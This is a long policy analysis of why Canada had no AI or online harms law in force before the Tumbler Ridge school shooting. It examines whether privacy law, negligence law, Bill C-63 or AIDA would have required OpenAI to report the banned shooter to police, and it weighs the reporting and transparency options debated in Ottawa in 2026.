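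He may have been right about AIDA. Most of those who wanted to split the bill wanted to pass the privacy reforms first, or to send AIDA away for redrafting. Senator Colin Deacon, who followed the bill closely, told The Hill Times in September 2025 (*Canada remains at the ‘wrong end of the data vacuum’*) that the privacy reforms would certainly have passed with less bickering and more political will, but he was not sure that AIDA would have. So bundling the two prevented Canada from getting a new privacy law, but it may also have kept AIDA before Parliament longer than it would have lasted alone.

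The case for splitting the bill is stronger if the government had done it early. The critics who wrote to Champagne in September 2023 believed that a redrafted AI bill could still take effect in 2025, the earliest date the government was planning for. That was optimistic, since the redraft would have needed consultation, three readings in each house and then regulations. But a separate AI bill would not have been held up by the dispute over the tribunal.

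Deacon also blamed "political indifference" and criticized the government for withholding its written amendments until witnesses had finished testifying. But Champagne sent the main packages of amendments in October and November 2023, while witnesses were still appearing. The ten months between the bill's introduction and its second reading vote are better evidence of indifference.

### Thirteen months without a replacement

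Part of the gap after January 2025 was unavoidable. The Liberals chose Mark Carney as leader on 9 March and the country voted on 28 April (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The new Parliament did not open until 26 May, so no bill could be introduced for more than four months. The government then had about eight and a half months to introduce one before the shooting.

Carney won and appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI. In his first speech as minister, on 10 June 2025, Solomon promised to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to a Canadian Press report republished by FIPA, a privacy group in British Columbia. He said he would focus on the economic benefits of AI and on protecting data and privacy, and that regulation should make sure "the horse doesn't kick people in the face". He told the same audience that he feared other countries would "leapfrog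 ahead of us", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa emphasizes need for 'competitive advantage' with AI*.

That month Solomon also introduced a slogan for his approach, "light, tight, [and] right". OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in the same month, as BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, later pointed out.

He told The Logic (2025), a business news outlet, that he would not bring AIDA back whole but was considering which parts to revive, and that he would consult before introducing anything. He said Canada could not regulate alone but also could not "have the Wild West". By September he was promising a privacy bill for late autumn but still had no date for AI legislation. The privacy bill, C-36, did not arrive until 2026, and according to Gowling WLG it contained nothing like AIDA.

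These statements by Solomon are the best evidence about the delay because he would have introduced the bill. He put privacy ahead of general AI rules and growth ahead of both. His priorities for the new AI ministry, which could have sped up an AI law, were helping AI companies grow, spreading the use of AI, increasing trust and building computing infrastructure under Canadian control.

Solomon also started a consultation on a new national AI strategy, rather than on a bill. In autumn 2025 his department set up an AI Strategy Task Force of researchers and business people for a "30-day sprint" to work on it. In his June speech he had scorned the idea of holding "a consultation with 5,000 people", but by late October, he said, 6,500 people had filled in the department's online form. He expected to publish the strategy at the end of the year or in January 2026, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon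 teases new AI laws as experts warn Canada is behind*. It was still unfinished when the shooting took place. The task force gave him a reason to wait before settling his policy, but he could still have drafted a narrower bill in the meantime.

At a conference in Montreal that October, Solomon said he would introduce legislation but gave another reason for caution, that "minority governments have their own climate". The Liberals were again short of a majority, and their House leader was worried that even the budget would fail. But lacking a majority is a weaker explanation for not introducing an AI bill than for failing to pass one. A government can introduce a bill without other parties' votes, and Trudeau's minority government had got Bill C-27 through second reading.

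BetaKit's report on the same conference raised the trade dispute with the United States, citing the digital services tax, a levy on large technology companies that Carney had dropped to keep trade talks going. US President Donald Trump then suspended the talks anyway over an Ontario television advertisement against tariffs. Dropping the tax shows that Carney's government would give up a measure American technology companies disliked when Washington pressed it, but not that ministers held back a finished AI bill for the same reason. Trade pressure may well have made them more cautious, especially as most of the companies such a law would cover are American, but Solomon's own economic policy gave him sufficient reason to be cautious.

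Others at the conference thought he was making a false choice. Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner, argued that strong enforcement and a strong economy were compatible, and Michael McGrath, the European Union's commissioner for justice and consumer protection, said rules help innovation. Deacon was impatient for a privacy law but closer to the government on AI, and thought Canada should "take its time to get it right".

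In the meantime Canada had a voluntary code for companies that develop or run generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Champagne launched it in September 2023 as a stopgap until AIDA took effect, but the bill lapsed, leaving no law to replace the code. Companies that sign promise to assess and reduce the risks of their systems, but nobody can fine them for breaking the promise. Before the launch, the civil liberties groups had called the work on the code a distraction from fixing AIDA.

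### The argument after the shooting

Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, who teaches health ethics at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, published *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada's AI Regulation Failure* (2026) five days after the public learned of the banned account. He argued that OpenAI had made a judgment it was not equipped to make, with no guidance from the law. Solomon had said on 21 February that all options were on the table. Bélisle-Pipon replied that the options were undefined because the two bills that could have supplied them had died, leaving only the voluntary code. He wrote that the people of Tumbler Ridge were living with the consequences of leaving those options open for too long.

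CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, published a similar argument on its website on 27 May. In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante blamed Parliament for failing to set any clear framework for what AI companies must do when their systems detect dangerous behaviour. The post carried a note that it was Giansante's opinion and not necessarily the clinic's position. According to Masse, CIPPIC had been among the groups that wanted AIDA separated from the privacy reforms, so it had not been pressing Parliament to pass Bill C-27 as it stood.

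Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia who studies internet policy, was more worried about haste. He told BetaKit that an update to Canada's privacy law was long overdue, but that policies written in response to a horrific crime often fail to prevent the next one and create new risks.

Solomon's public statements that week were mostly about what he would do next. After meeting OpenAI on 24 February, he said that a company's internal review was "not sufficient when public safety is at stake" and promised more on standards and accountability within weeks. His tone was firmer than in June. But he had earlier defended the pace by arguing that Canada should consult first, avoid acting alone and not "choke off" its own companies, and that position still stood.

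The government's schedule for AIDA limits how much anyone can blame on the thirteen months. The government planned two years between royal assent and entry into force, so Parliament would have had to pass AIDA by June 2023 for it to be in force when OpenAI banned the account, and by February 2024 for it to be in force on the day of the shooting. The committee had not begun its study in June 2023 and was still hearing witnesses in February 2024.

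## Whether any law, in force or proposed, would have required a report to police

No Canadian law in force in June 2025 required OpenAI to tell the police about Van Rootselaar. Federal privacy law would have let the company report her if the facts were serious enough. Neither Bill C-63 nor AIDA would have required it to, even if Parliament had passed both in time. It is harder to know whether a report would have saved anyone, and the answer depends a good deal on the guns in her home.

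### What the law in force allowed

People and companies in Canada generally have no duty to tell the police about a crime, even one they expect. The Criminal Code makes an exception for treason, and other statutes put reporting duties on particular trades. Police do not seem to have treated OpenAI's silence as a crime. When the RCMP applied in March 2026 for an order to obtain the chat records, Constable Jonathan Paquin wrote that "to the best of my knowledge" the company was not under investigation, according to CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026).

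OpenAI also had to consider whether it was allowed to report her. The federal privacy statute for companies, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), normally forbids companies to disclose personal information without consent. One exception, in section 7(3)(e), lets a company give information to someone who needs it because of "an emergency that threatens the life, health or security of an individual". This test is narrower than the "risk of significant harm" that some news reports mentioned.

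A company that discloses a living person's information under this exception must tell that person in writing, without delay. OpenAI would have had to write to a 17-year-old to say that it had reported her to the police.

The word "imminent" does not appear in the clause, but an emergency is usually close at hand. OpenAI had concluded that it could see no imminent attack, so its lawyers might have doubted that the exception applied. Paragraph (d) also allows disclosure, and it does not require a letter to the user. Under it, a company can give information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to an offence that someone has committed or is about to commit. This test is also hard to meet, because writing about a shooting is not normally an offence.

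PIPEDA and British Columbia's privacy act for companies have similar exceptions that permit disclosure when there is a threat to health or safety, but neither requires it. OpenAI would have risked little by mistakenly disclosing the user's information. Under PIPEDA, the Privacy Commissioner can investigate and recommend changes but cannot fine a company for a mistaken disclosure, although the user could then have asked the Federal Court for damages.

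One federal law, from 2011, did require internet companies to report users to the police, but only for offences involving child sexual abuse material. A company that provides an internet service to the public must notify police as soon as feasible if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has used the service to commit such an offence. It must then preserve the relevant data for 21 days. The law does not require companies to search for the material. It defines an internet service as one that provides internet access, content hosting or email, so it may not have covered chatbots. The conversations that led to Van Rootselaar's ban were also about gun violence, which the law does not cover.

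Giansante compared AI companies with banks, which must report transactions they suspect of involving money laundering or terrorist financing, and with health professionals, who, Giansante wrote, must report patients who pose a serious threat. The comparison with banks is sound, but the one with health professionals is weaker, because much of the Canadian law on dangerous patients permits disclosure but doesn't require it.

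The leading case is *Smith v. Jones* (1999). A man charged with aggravated sexual assault told a psychiatrist hired by his lawyer that he planned to kidnap and kill women. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the psychiatrist to disclose this despite lawyer-client privilege, but did not create a duty to do so. The Court considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether they faced death or serious injury, and whether the danger was imminent. To count as imminent, the threat had to create a sense of urgency, but the violence could be some way off. OpenAI seems to have used the word more strictly, and a reviewer who followed the Court's reading might have reported a case to police that OpenAI did not.

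### Whether negligence law imposed a duty to warn

A court could in theory have found a duty that Parliament had not legislated. Anyone who sues for negligence in Canada must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. If earlier cases do not settle whether a duty exists, judges ask whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether the two sides had a close enough relationship to make a duty fair. They then consider whether wider policy reasons weigh against it. By June 2025 no Canadian court had held that an AI company owed a duty to strangers whom one of its users might attack.

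The Supreme Court has been reluctant to hold people liable for failing to stop someone else from causing harm. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), a guest drove home drunk from a private party and hit another car, paralysing a teenage passenger. The Court held that the hosts owed her no duty of care. It was more open to imposing duties on businesses and others whose role carries some responsibility to the public. Bars, for example, can be liable when a customer they overserved injures someone.

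Victims' families can argue that OpenAI was more like the bar than the party host. It ran ChatGPT as a business, monitored how people used it, and had judged Van Rootselaar's conduct bad enough to ban her. OpenAI can answer that it had no control over her outside ChatGPT and, perhaps more strongly, that it did not know whom she might attack. In 1998 an Ontario court held the Toronto police liable for failing to warn women about a serial rapist, but the police knew which neighbourhood he was attacking in and what kind of apartment he chose. The accounts of Van Rootselaar's June conversations that came out in February 2026 mention gun violence but no particular school or person.

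So negligence law imposed no established duty to warn, though a court might recognise one. The lawsuits over the shooting may test similar arguments. Even a ruling for the families would be a poor substitute for a reporting rule, because it would award money after the harm and leave companies to work out when they should call the police.

### Bill C-63 as drafted

Bill C-63 would not have covered ChatGPT. Section 2 defined a social media service as a website or application "the primary purpose of which is to facilitate interprovincial or international online communication" between its users, by letting them "access and share content". People mostly use ChatGPT to exchange messages with software. They can share links to conversations, but that is hardly the product's primary purpose. The cabinet could have decided which social media services were big enough to regulate, but that power did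 not extend to other kinds of service.

Geist argued in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that this was deliberate. He wrote that the bill was about harmful posts reaching large audiences, whereas normally only the user and the company can see what someone types into a chatbot. He found further support in two other sections, which the government had included after the backlash against its 2021 plan.

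Section 6 exempted private messaging features, meaning those that let a user send something to a limited number of users they choose. Geist thought chatbot conversations were much closer to this than to social media posts. Under section 7, the bill did not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, with a narrow exception for child sexual abuse material. Geist thought a rule meant to catch dangerous chatbot users would almost inevitably involve analysing private exchanges, and he saw no good reason to give a prompt less protection than an email or a search query. He added that the Department of Justice had relied on both sections to explain why the bill complied with the Charter. Removing them would therefore have made the rest of the bill harder to defend in court.

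He is clearly right about section 2. His use of section 6 is less convincing, because that section protected messages between users, and someone typing to ChatGPT has not chosen another user to receive the message. If Parliament had widened section 2 and left section 6 unchanged, AI companies would have had to argue that a chatbot is a private messaging feature, and they might well have lost.

Section 7 also matters less to the Tumbler Ridge case than it first appears, because OpenAI found the account by scanning conversations, which no law required it to do. A duty to report what a company has already found would not have forced OpenAI to search for anything, just as the 2011 law on child sexual abuse material does not force companies to search. Geist's worry about surveillance still applies, though. Companies under such a duty might scan less to have less to report, and a government that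 noticed this would be tempted to make scanning compulsory.

In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo sent to Solomon and Miller on 24 February, McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes (2026) instead urged the government to bring back Parts 1 and 4 of the bill and add chatbots to the definition of a regulated service. They had already proposed covering chatbots in the law in a submission to the government's AI task force. They thought the rest of the bill's design, including the regulator and the duty to act responsibly, was ready to use.

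That shows the government chose the exclusion and could have reversed it, but doing so would have taken more than a new definition. The duty to act responsibly dealt with users' exposure to harmful content on a service. That could apply to what a chatbot tells its user, but it fits a user's own violent prompts badly, because no other user sees them and the people in danger may never have used the service. Parliament would have had to add a duty to address that danger.

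Procedure was a smaller obstacle. A Commons committee normally cannot amend a bill beyond the scope members approved at second reading. Bill C-63 never reached that vote, so the government could have replaced it with a broader bill or asked the House to let the committee go further. Champagne's attempt to add general-purpose systems to AIDA shows that ministers were willing to make large changes to a bill midway. But no such change to C-63 was ready when it lapsed, and a new regulator would have needed time to hire staff and write rules. Even if the bill had passed in late 2024, those rules would probably not have applied to OpenAI by June 2025.

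Even a wider Bill C-63 would not have required a report to police, because Part 1 contained no duty to report threats of violence. Owen and Hayes did not want mandatory reporting to be the main response. They thought that making companies disclose private conversations on a large scale was in tension with the Charter, and that reporting works only as a last resort, when the harm is already close.

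Their case for including chatbots was mostly that the government would have known more. A regulator would have learnt how OpenAI flagged conversations, when it referred them to police and how it handled cases across borders, and ministers would not have had to find out from *The Wall Street Journal*. This argument is persuasive but limited, because a regulator that knew about the threshold might have accepted it. The government's narrower 2021 proposal used an imminence test, and Laidlaw told the Canadian Press that any legal baseline was likely to be close to OpenAI's existing policy. A regulator could have changed what happened in June only if it thought the threshold was too high and had the power to make OpenAI lower it.

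### AIDA

As introduced, AIDA did not make clear whether it covered ChatGPT. Champagne's November 2023 amendments largely settled the question by adding a category for general-purpose systems, which would have included a chatbot that answers questions on almost any subject. The category came with duties before and after release.

Those duties could not have applied in June 2025. Even if Parliament had passed the amended bill on 28 November 2023, the day Champagne sent his text to the committee, the government's two-year schedule would have delayed them until late November 2025 at the earliest. That was five months after OpenAI banned the account and more than two months before the attack.

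AIDA's duties concerned harm that an AI system might cause, such as injury from bad output or unjustified discrimination, rather than the danger posed by a particular user. A company assessing the foreseeable uses of a chatbot would probably have had to consider that someone might use it to plan violence. It could have met that duty by training the model to refuse such requests and banning people who made them. OpenAI did ban Van Rootselaar, so its safeguards might have appeared to work in her case.

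The closest AIDA came to such a requirement was its duty to report serious incidents, which in the original bill was a duty to notify the minister of likely "material harm". This duty could arguably have applied if ChatGPT had encouraged Van Rootselaar. The argument would have been much weaker if ChatGPT had merely received her messages, because the harm would have come from the user. In both cases the notice would have gone to the officials who regulated AI. AIDA contained no duty to pass a user's threats to police, so it would not have required the report that OpenAI decided against.

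### Whether a report would have prevented the attack

Eby said on 23 February that it "looks like" OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the killings. OpenAI did have an opportunity to alert police, but an alert would have prevented the attack only if officers had found Van Rootselaar, taken the report seriously, and done something that still had an effect eight months later.

Police could probably have found her easily. OpenAI was asking how to reach the RCMP a day after police released her name, so its records must have contained something that linked her to an account. Police also knew her. They had gone to the family home several times over her mental health, most recently in spring 2025, shortly before OpenAI banned her account, on a call that involved self-harm. She had also spent time in hospital under British Columbia's Mental Health Act. In the US case against James Bryant, the man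 accused of conspiring with her, an FBI agent swore that the two lost contact while she was in an institution after setting fire to her room, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI reveals what was in the killer's mind in Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026).

Another report might have changed little, because police had already seen many warning signs and nothing they did prevented the attack. But the known calls mostly concerned the danger she posed to herself, and days of messages about shooting people would have suggested a danger to others. Officers who knew about the fire and the guns would also have had more reason to worry than an OpenAI reviewer who probably knew about neither.

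A report in June could not have included the most alarming evidence, because most of it did not exist yet. Bryant and Van Rootselaar used Discord, a messaging service. The FBI agent swore that they spoke every day in the six months before the attack, and prosecutors date their discussions of the preparations from November. Police would have learned of the plan itself only by continuing to check on Van Rootselaar through the autumn or by hearing from someone else.

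Her second ChatGPT account might have given OpenAI another chance to report her to police. Giansante wrote that she went on using "various accounts" after the ban, but the police documents that CFJC Today described mention only two. The FBI told Canadian investigators about them on 15 February, five days after the shooting, and on 6 March a judge gave OpenAI 14 days to hand over the records. Paquin wrote that OpenAI had volunteered that the accounts contained relevant information, but any further description is redacted in the released documents. They therefore don't show whether she discussed the attack on the second account in the weeks before it. If she did, OpenAI's failure to detect that account may have mattered more than its decision in June.

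### What police could have done with a tip

Officers could have gone to the house and asked to speak to her and her mother. Under section 28 of the Mental Health Act, they could also have taken her to be examined if they believed she appeared to have a mental disorder and was acting in a way likely to endanger herself or others. Officers can base that belief on information from other people, so a report from OpenAI could have counted. A doctor who found that she met the Act's criteria could have admitted her for up to 48 hours, or up to a month with a second doctor's agreement. Longer detention would have required further medical certificates. June's messages alone probably would not have kept her in hospital until February.

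Criminal charges were less likely. Threatening to kill people is an offence, but prosecutors would have had to prove that she meant her words as a threat, and a scenario typed to a chatbot may not meet that test. With the attorney general's consent, a judge can also restrict someone for up to a year without a conviction if there are reasonable grounds to fear that the person will commit a serious violent offence. The messages OpenAI held and her history might have been part of the evidence for such an order.

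The most useful power was probably the power to seize guns under section 117.04 of the Criminal Code. Police can get a warrant to seize a person's weapons if having them puts that person or others at risk, and in urgent cases they can act without a warrant. They must return the weapons unless they apply to a court within 30 days for an order to keep them. The court can also ban the person from having guns for up to five years.

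The guns may not have been Van Rootselaar's. Her licence for minors, which had let her borrow guns but not own them, expired in 2024. Her mother, Jennifer Jacobs, had a valid adult licence. If police could not show that it was unsafe for Jacobs to have guns, they could have asked a court to ban Van Rootselaar from having any and then to restrict the guns of anyone living with her. This takes two steps and a good deal of evidence, but it addresses the relevant danger of a teenager having access to someone else's guns.

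### The guns that police seized and returned

The day after the attack, officials said that police had seized guns from the home "a couple of years ago" and that the guns went back to their owner after a successful court petition, Global News reported. The province's chief provincial court judge, Melissa Gillespie, later said that the two local court registries had no formal written application from Jacobs about the seized guns, according to paNOW's *Guns in photo posted by Tumbler Ridge shooter's mother were legal* (2026). Both statements could be true if someone else owned the guns or if the application was made at another court. Police might also have returned the guns without an application from the owner, but that would not fit the officials' account of a petition.

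Whether any of those guns was used in the attack is disputed. On 13 February the RCMP said in its *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) that it had never seized the main weapon used at the school or the shotgun believed to have killed Jacobs and her son. It did not know where the main weapon had come from. If that is still correct, keeping the guns it had once held might not have stopped the attack.

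The American evidence suggests otherwise. According to the FBI's complaint, Van Rootselaar told Bryant that she intended to use an SKS, a semi-automatic rifle legal in Canada, which police had confiscated and then returned (The Canadian Press, *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control*, 2026). Bryant told officers that she stole guns and ammunition from the family's gun safe and hid them in her room (The Canadian Press, *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP*, 2026). A later court filing alleges that the RCMP returned a gun Van Rootselaar used in the shooting (Global News, *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge*).

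The RCMP may have made a mistake in its first days, when it was still tracing the weapons. She may also have brought the SKS but done most of the shooting with another weapon, or what she told Bryant may have been untrue. The Canadian authorities have not said which. RCMP Commissioner Mike Duheme refused to release details of the guns because the investigation was still active (Bronskill, 2026, *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*). In October, Anandasangaree called it "irresponsible" to name the guns and denied that the decision not to do so was political.

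People on both sides of Canada's gun debate have focused on her access to weapons. Rod Giltaca of the Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, which represents gun owners, asked on CJDC-TV how guns got anywhere near her after so many warning signs. PolySeSouvient, a gun control group, wants the government to ban the SKS. Their remedies differ, but both would have addressed a danger that police knew about without OpenAI's help.

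Knowing when police returned the guns would help show what a report could have done. A relative told *The Globe and Mail* that police returned them about a month before the attack. Some evidence suggests that the family had guns at home well before then. In August 2024 Jacobs posted a photograph of a cabinet, in which a retired RCMP weapons officer identified an SKS and a Kriss Vector, a semi-automatic that the government banned that December. Van Rootselaar sent Bryant pictures of a Kriss Vector in 2025. But police may have held only some of the family's guns, and Van Rootselaar's pictures could have been old.

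If police returned the guns before June 2025, a report from OpenAI would have had to persuade them to seize the guns again. If the relative is right, police still had the guns when OpenAI banned the account, and could have shown a court her messages as a reason not to return them.

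## The options debated in Ottawa, February to May 2026

Much of the evidence about the guns came out only later in 2026. In late February, ministers focused on OpenAI's decision not to call the police and on whether the law should keep leaving such decisions to companies. By the end of May, officials, advisers and academics had discussed five main options. Parliament could require companies to report threats, make them publish their reporting rules, put chatbots under an online harms regulator, create an independent body to assess what companies found, or leave the law unchanged and rely on the companies' promises.

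### The February meeting and OpenAI's letter

Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa, where they met him, Miller, Fraser and Anandasangaree on the evening of 24 February. According to BetaKit, OpenAI explained how it identifies an "imminent and credible risk", how cases move from software to human reviewers, and how it handles referrals that may involve young people. They did not discuss the details of Van Rootselaar's account because the RCMP was still investigating.

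The ministers were disappointed. Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Solomon said Canadians expected AI companies to pass on credible warnings of violence "in a timely and responsible way" and complained that OpenAI had brought no substantial new safety measures. Fraser said the next day that if changes were not "forthcoming very quickly", "the government's going to be making changes". The ministers told Global News that any action would focus on the threshold for referring users to police.

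Fraser had no bill ready to back up this threat. Miller had said before the meeting that he would not tie his online safety bill to Tumbler Ridge and could not discuss its timing, Q107 reported. Solomon wanted to give OpenAI a chance to report back before ministers turned to legislation. He said the case had not changed the government's approach to regulating AI but that "the urgency has changed", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The government had not yet met with Google, Meta or Anthropic, which run competing chatbots, about their rules.

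O'Leary replied for OpenAI on 26 February, writing that the company had started working several months earlier with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to refine its referral criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped to assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI could refer a user when there might be a risk of imminent violence, even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.

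OpenAI had relaxed the evidence it needed but kept the word "imminent" in its criteria, so it was still looking for violence that might be close. This makes it hard to assess the company's claim that it would now report the June account. Several days of violent scenarios might meet the new criteria even without a target or a date, but the attack was almost eight months away. O'Leary did not explain how the account would have qualified, and nobody outside the company could check without seeing the messages.

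Global News asked OpenAI for the exact date the criteria changed, but had not received it when it published *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If the new criteria took effect before 10 February, Van Rootselaar's account met the criteria for a report while there was still time to make one, but OpenAI did not apply them to the accounts it had already closed.

In a video call with Altman on 4 March, Solomon asked OpenAI to apply its new standards to old cases and send the RCMP any that it should have reported. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the request covered every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year. Solomon said Altman had confirmed that the review was under way, but OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following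 Solomon meeting*).

In *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, an article on a local news site, Ernst quotes the minister's account of the other commitments. OpenAI would set up a direct contact with the RCMP, refer users in distress to local services, and consider how to involve Canadian experts in reviewing high-risk cases. It would also give the government a report on its new systems for finding dangerous users and people who return after a ban. Solomon said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal research body, to examine OpenAI's model and advise him. Several of these commitments were already in O'Leary's letter, so Solomon's most important gain from the call was probably the review of old cases.

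Eby spoke to Altman the next day. Altman agreed to apologise to Tumbler Ridge and to help develop recommendations for mandatory reporting, according to RED FM's *OpenAI CEO to apologize to Tumbler Ridge community* (2026). So OpenAI was not opposing a legal duty to report, at least in public.

### The expert group returns

The government also went back to the experts who had advised it in 2022. Patriquin (2026) reported in *Feds reconvene Trudeau-era online harms panel amid chatbot fears*, for The Logic, that Miller's department wrote to them on 26 February, the same day as O'Leary's letter. Until then they had played no formal part in Carney's plans for online harms. Miller met them on 11 March. The Government of Canada (2026) named eleven members, including Laidlaw and Taylor Owen, and sought their advice on a "limited and targeted set of issues" that had arisen since 2022, including chatbots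 and AI companions. Laidlaw and Owen were advising the government on a question they were also debating in public.

The department's questions to the group showed that the policy was unsettled. Patriquin and Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa mulls workaround to pass online harms bill without tackling AI* that officials asked whether companies should have to tell the authorities about imminent threats of violence. The officials also suggested leaving chatbots out of the online harms bill at first, so that arguments about AI would not delay the rest of it. The cabinet could bring rules for chatbots into force later, "after sufficient consultation and regulatory design".

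Officials had some reason to worry about delay after losing two bills. But the plan would have repeated a feature of AIDA that critics had attacked in 2022, since members of Parliament would have voted without knowing what the rules on chatbots would be. It would also have allowed the cabinet to never make those rules.

The questions also covered a social media ban for children aged 14 and under. Chambers of commerce in Tumbler Ridge and Prince George urged governments to keep children under 16 off AI tools. Giansante replied that an age limit does not settle what a company must do when it finds an alarming user of any age. Neither limit would have applied to Van Rootselaar in June 2025, when she was 17.

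### Requiring companies to report threats

Supporters of mandatory reporting argued that a company has little reason to report a user if it faces no consequences for staying silent. Giansante wrote that companies that set their own thresholds and face no penalty for mistakes will keep choosing inaction. Eby, who wanted a single national threshold, said the case showed that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". A common rule would also keep a user's chance of coming to police attention from depending on which chatbot they used.

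Laidlaw thought a reporting provision "should be on the table", but said it would be hard to write a law that covered serious threats that were not imminent without sending police too many reports. A law that sent police every possible suspicion was "just not workable", she told the Canadian Press, because they could not handle the volume and the reports would include a lot of behaviour that was not a problem.

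Part of the difficulty is that attackers are so rare that even a fairly accurate detector would mostly flag other people. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real chatbot. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot in a year, and five of them will go on to commit a serious attack. Software scans their messages and flags four of the five, but it also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users, or about 10,000 people. Only four of the roughly 10,004 people flagged would be attackers.

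Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose strict reviewers clear 99% of them but also wrongly clear one of the four attackers. They report 103 people to the police, three of whom are attackers. If Parliament then fines companies for missing an attacker, the reviewers become more cautious. They report all four attackers but clear only 90% of the false alarms.

| Group (illustrative numbers) | Attackers | Other users | Chance that a person in the group is an attacker |
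|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 5 | 9,999,995 | 1 in 2 million |
| Users the software flags | 4 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 2,500 |
| Users strict reviewers report | 3 | about 100 | about 1 in 34 |
| Users reviewers report when they fear a fine | 4 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 250 |

With the fine, police learn of one more attacker and about 900 more people who would not have attacked anyone. Whether that is worth it depends on what police do with a report. Most people would probably accept 900 extra reports to find one attacker if an officer checks a database and makes a phone call, but if armed officers turn up at 900 homes, some of those visits may do serious harm. The example also oversimplifies the choice, because some of the 900 may be in danger themselves, and police may fail to stop an attacker they have found.

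In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, argued that reporting rules for other industries are a poor model. Diab accepted that banks must report suspicious transactions and doctors must report suspected child abuse, but argued that an AI company has to predict what someone will do from fragments of conversation. People write violent things to chatbots when they are working on a crime novel, playing a game or venting. Health professionals find such predictions hard even when they know the person's history and access to weapons. A company that knows neither, and risks a penalty for not reporting, will report too much.

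Diab is right about the incentive. The point about missing context is less decisive, because police already had much of that context in this case. They knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health and the guns in her home, and OpenAI had her messages. When a company has only some of the relevant information, that can be a reason to send it to someone who has the rest. Police could sort reports by checking them against their own records, and a report about her would probably have stood out. That check would not help with an attacker unknown to police.

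OpenAI's later figures also suggest that reporting need not overwhelm the police. The company said in a 30 October post that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). That is not many for a service with hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI chose the criteria for those referrals, and a legal duty backed by fines could produce far more.

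Privacy was the other main objection. Geist told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw little difference between that and monitoring chatbot conversations. Amber Mac, a Canadian technology commentator, did see a difference, because chatbots are "designed to be agreeable and persuasive". Unlike an email service, a chatbot answers the person writing and may encourage them. This is a good reason to regulate what chatbots say to users, but a weaker reason to give users' messages to the police, since someone can confide in a chatbot as privately as in a friend.

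Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, feared that once the government had the power to demand personal data, it would keep finding new reasons to do so. Owen replied that companies were already monitoring conversations without any regulation, and that the public did not know how they used what they found. Osman (2026) quotes both in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*. Owen's reply weakens the argument that chats would stay private without a new law, but it does not address Cavoukian's concern about further government demands.

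Diab and Bélisle-Pipon also both raised the possibility that users might stop confiding in chatbots if they thought a conversation could lead to a police visit. This is plausible, especially for people who use a chatbot because they are afraid to talk to anyone else, but Bélisle-Pipon wrote in *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* (March 2026) that nobody had studied the effect.

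A narrow duty could avoid many of these objections, which are strongest against a broad one. Parliament could require a report only when trained reviewers had read a conversation and concluded that the user posed a serious danger to others. It could protect companies that made honest mistakes and penalise only those that ignored their reviewers' conclusions. Such a law would not require new scanning. It might have covered the June decision if, as the Wall Street Journal's sources say, some employees saw a sign of real-world violence and their leaders overruled them. But a company could avoid the duty by telling reviewers to write more guarded conclusions, so an outsider would still have to check how the company made its decisions.

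### Making companies publish their thresholds

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist argued that the case had exposed a lack of information about how companies act, which was why Solomon had to call executives to a meeting to learn their safety rules. Geist wanted the law first to make companies disclose those rules in full, including their standard for contacting the authorities rather than only banning a user. Companies would also publish each year how many disclosures they made to governments and police. If the published standards turned out to be too strict, the government could then work out uniform ones. He called for an AI Transparency Act in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 259* (Geist, 2026).

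This option has the great advantage of requiring no new surveillance and sending nobody's messages to the police. It also fits his view of the June decision. He thought OpenAI's process sounded "quite reasonable" and that people should judge the company, without hindsight, on whether it had followed that process. Nobody outside OpenAI could make that judgment in February 2026, and a disclosure law would have helped.

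But disclosure would probably not have led to a report in June. Publishing a rule changes it only if someone reads it, disagrees and can press the company. OpenAI published a version of its threshold in August 2025, more than five months before the attack. Anyone in the Canadian government could have read that the company reported only "imminent" threats to others, but no minister objected publicly until after the attack.

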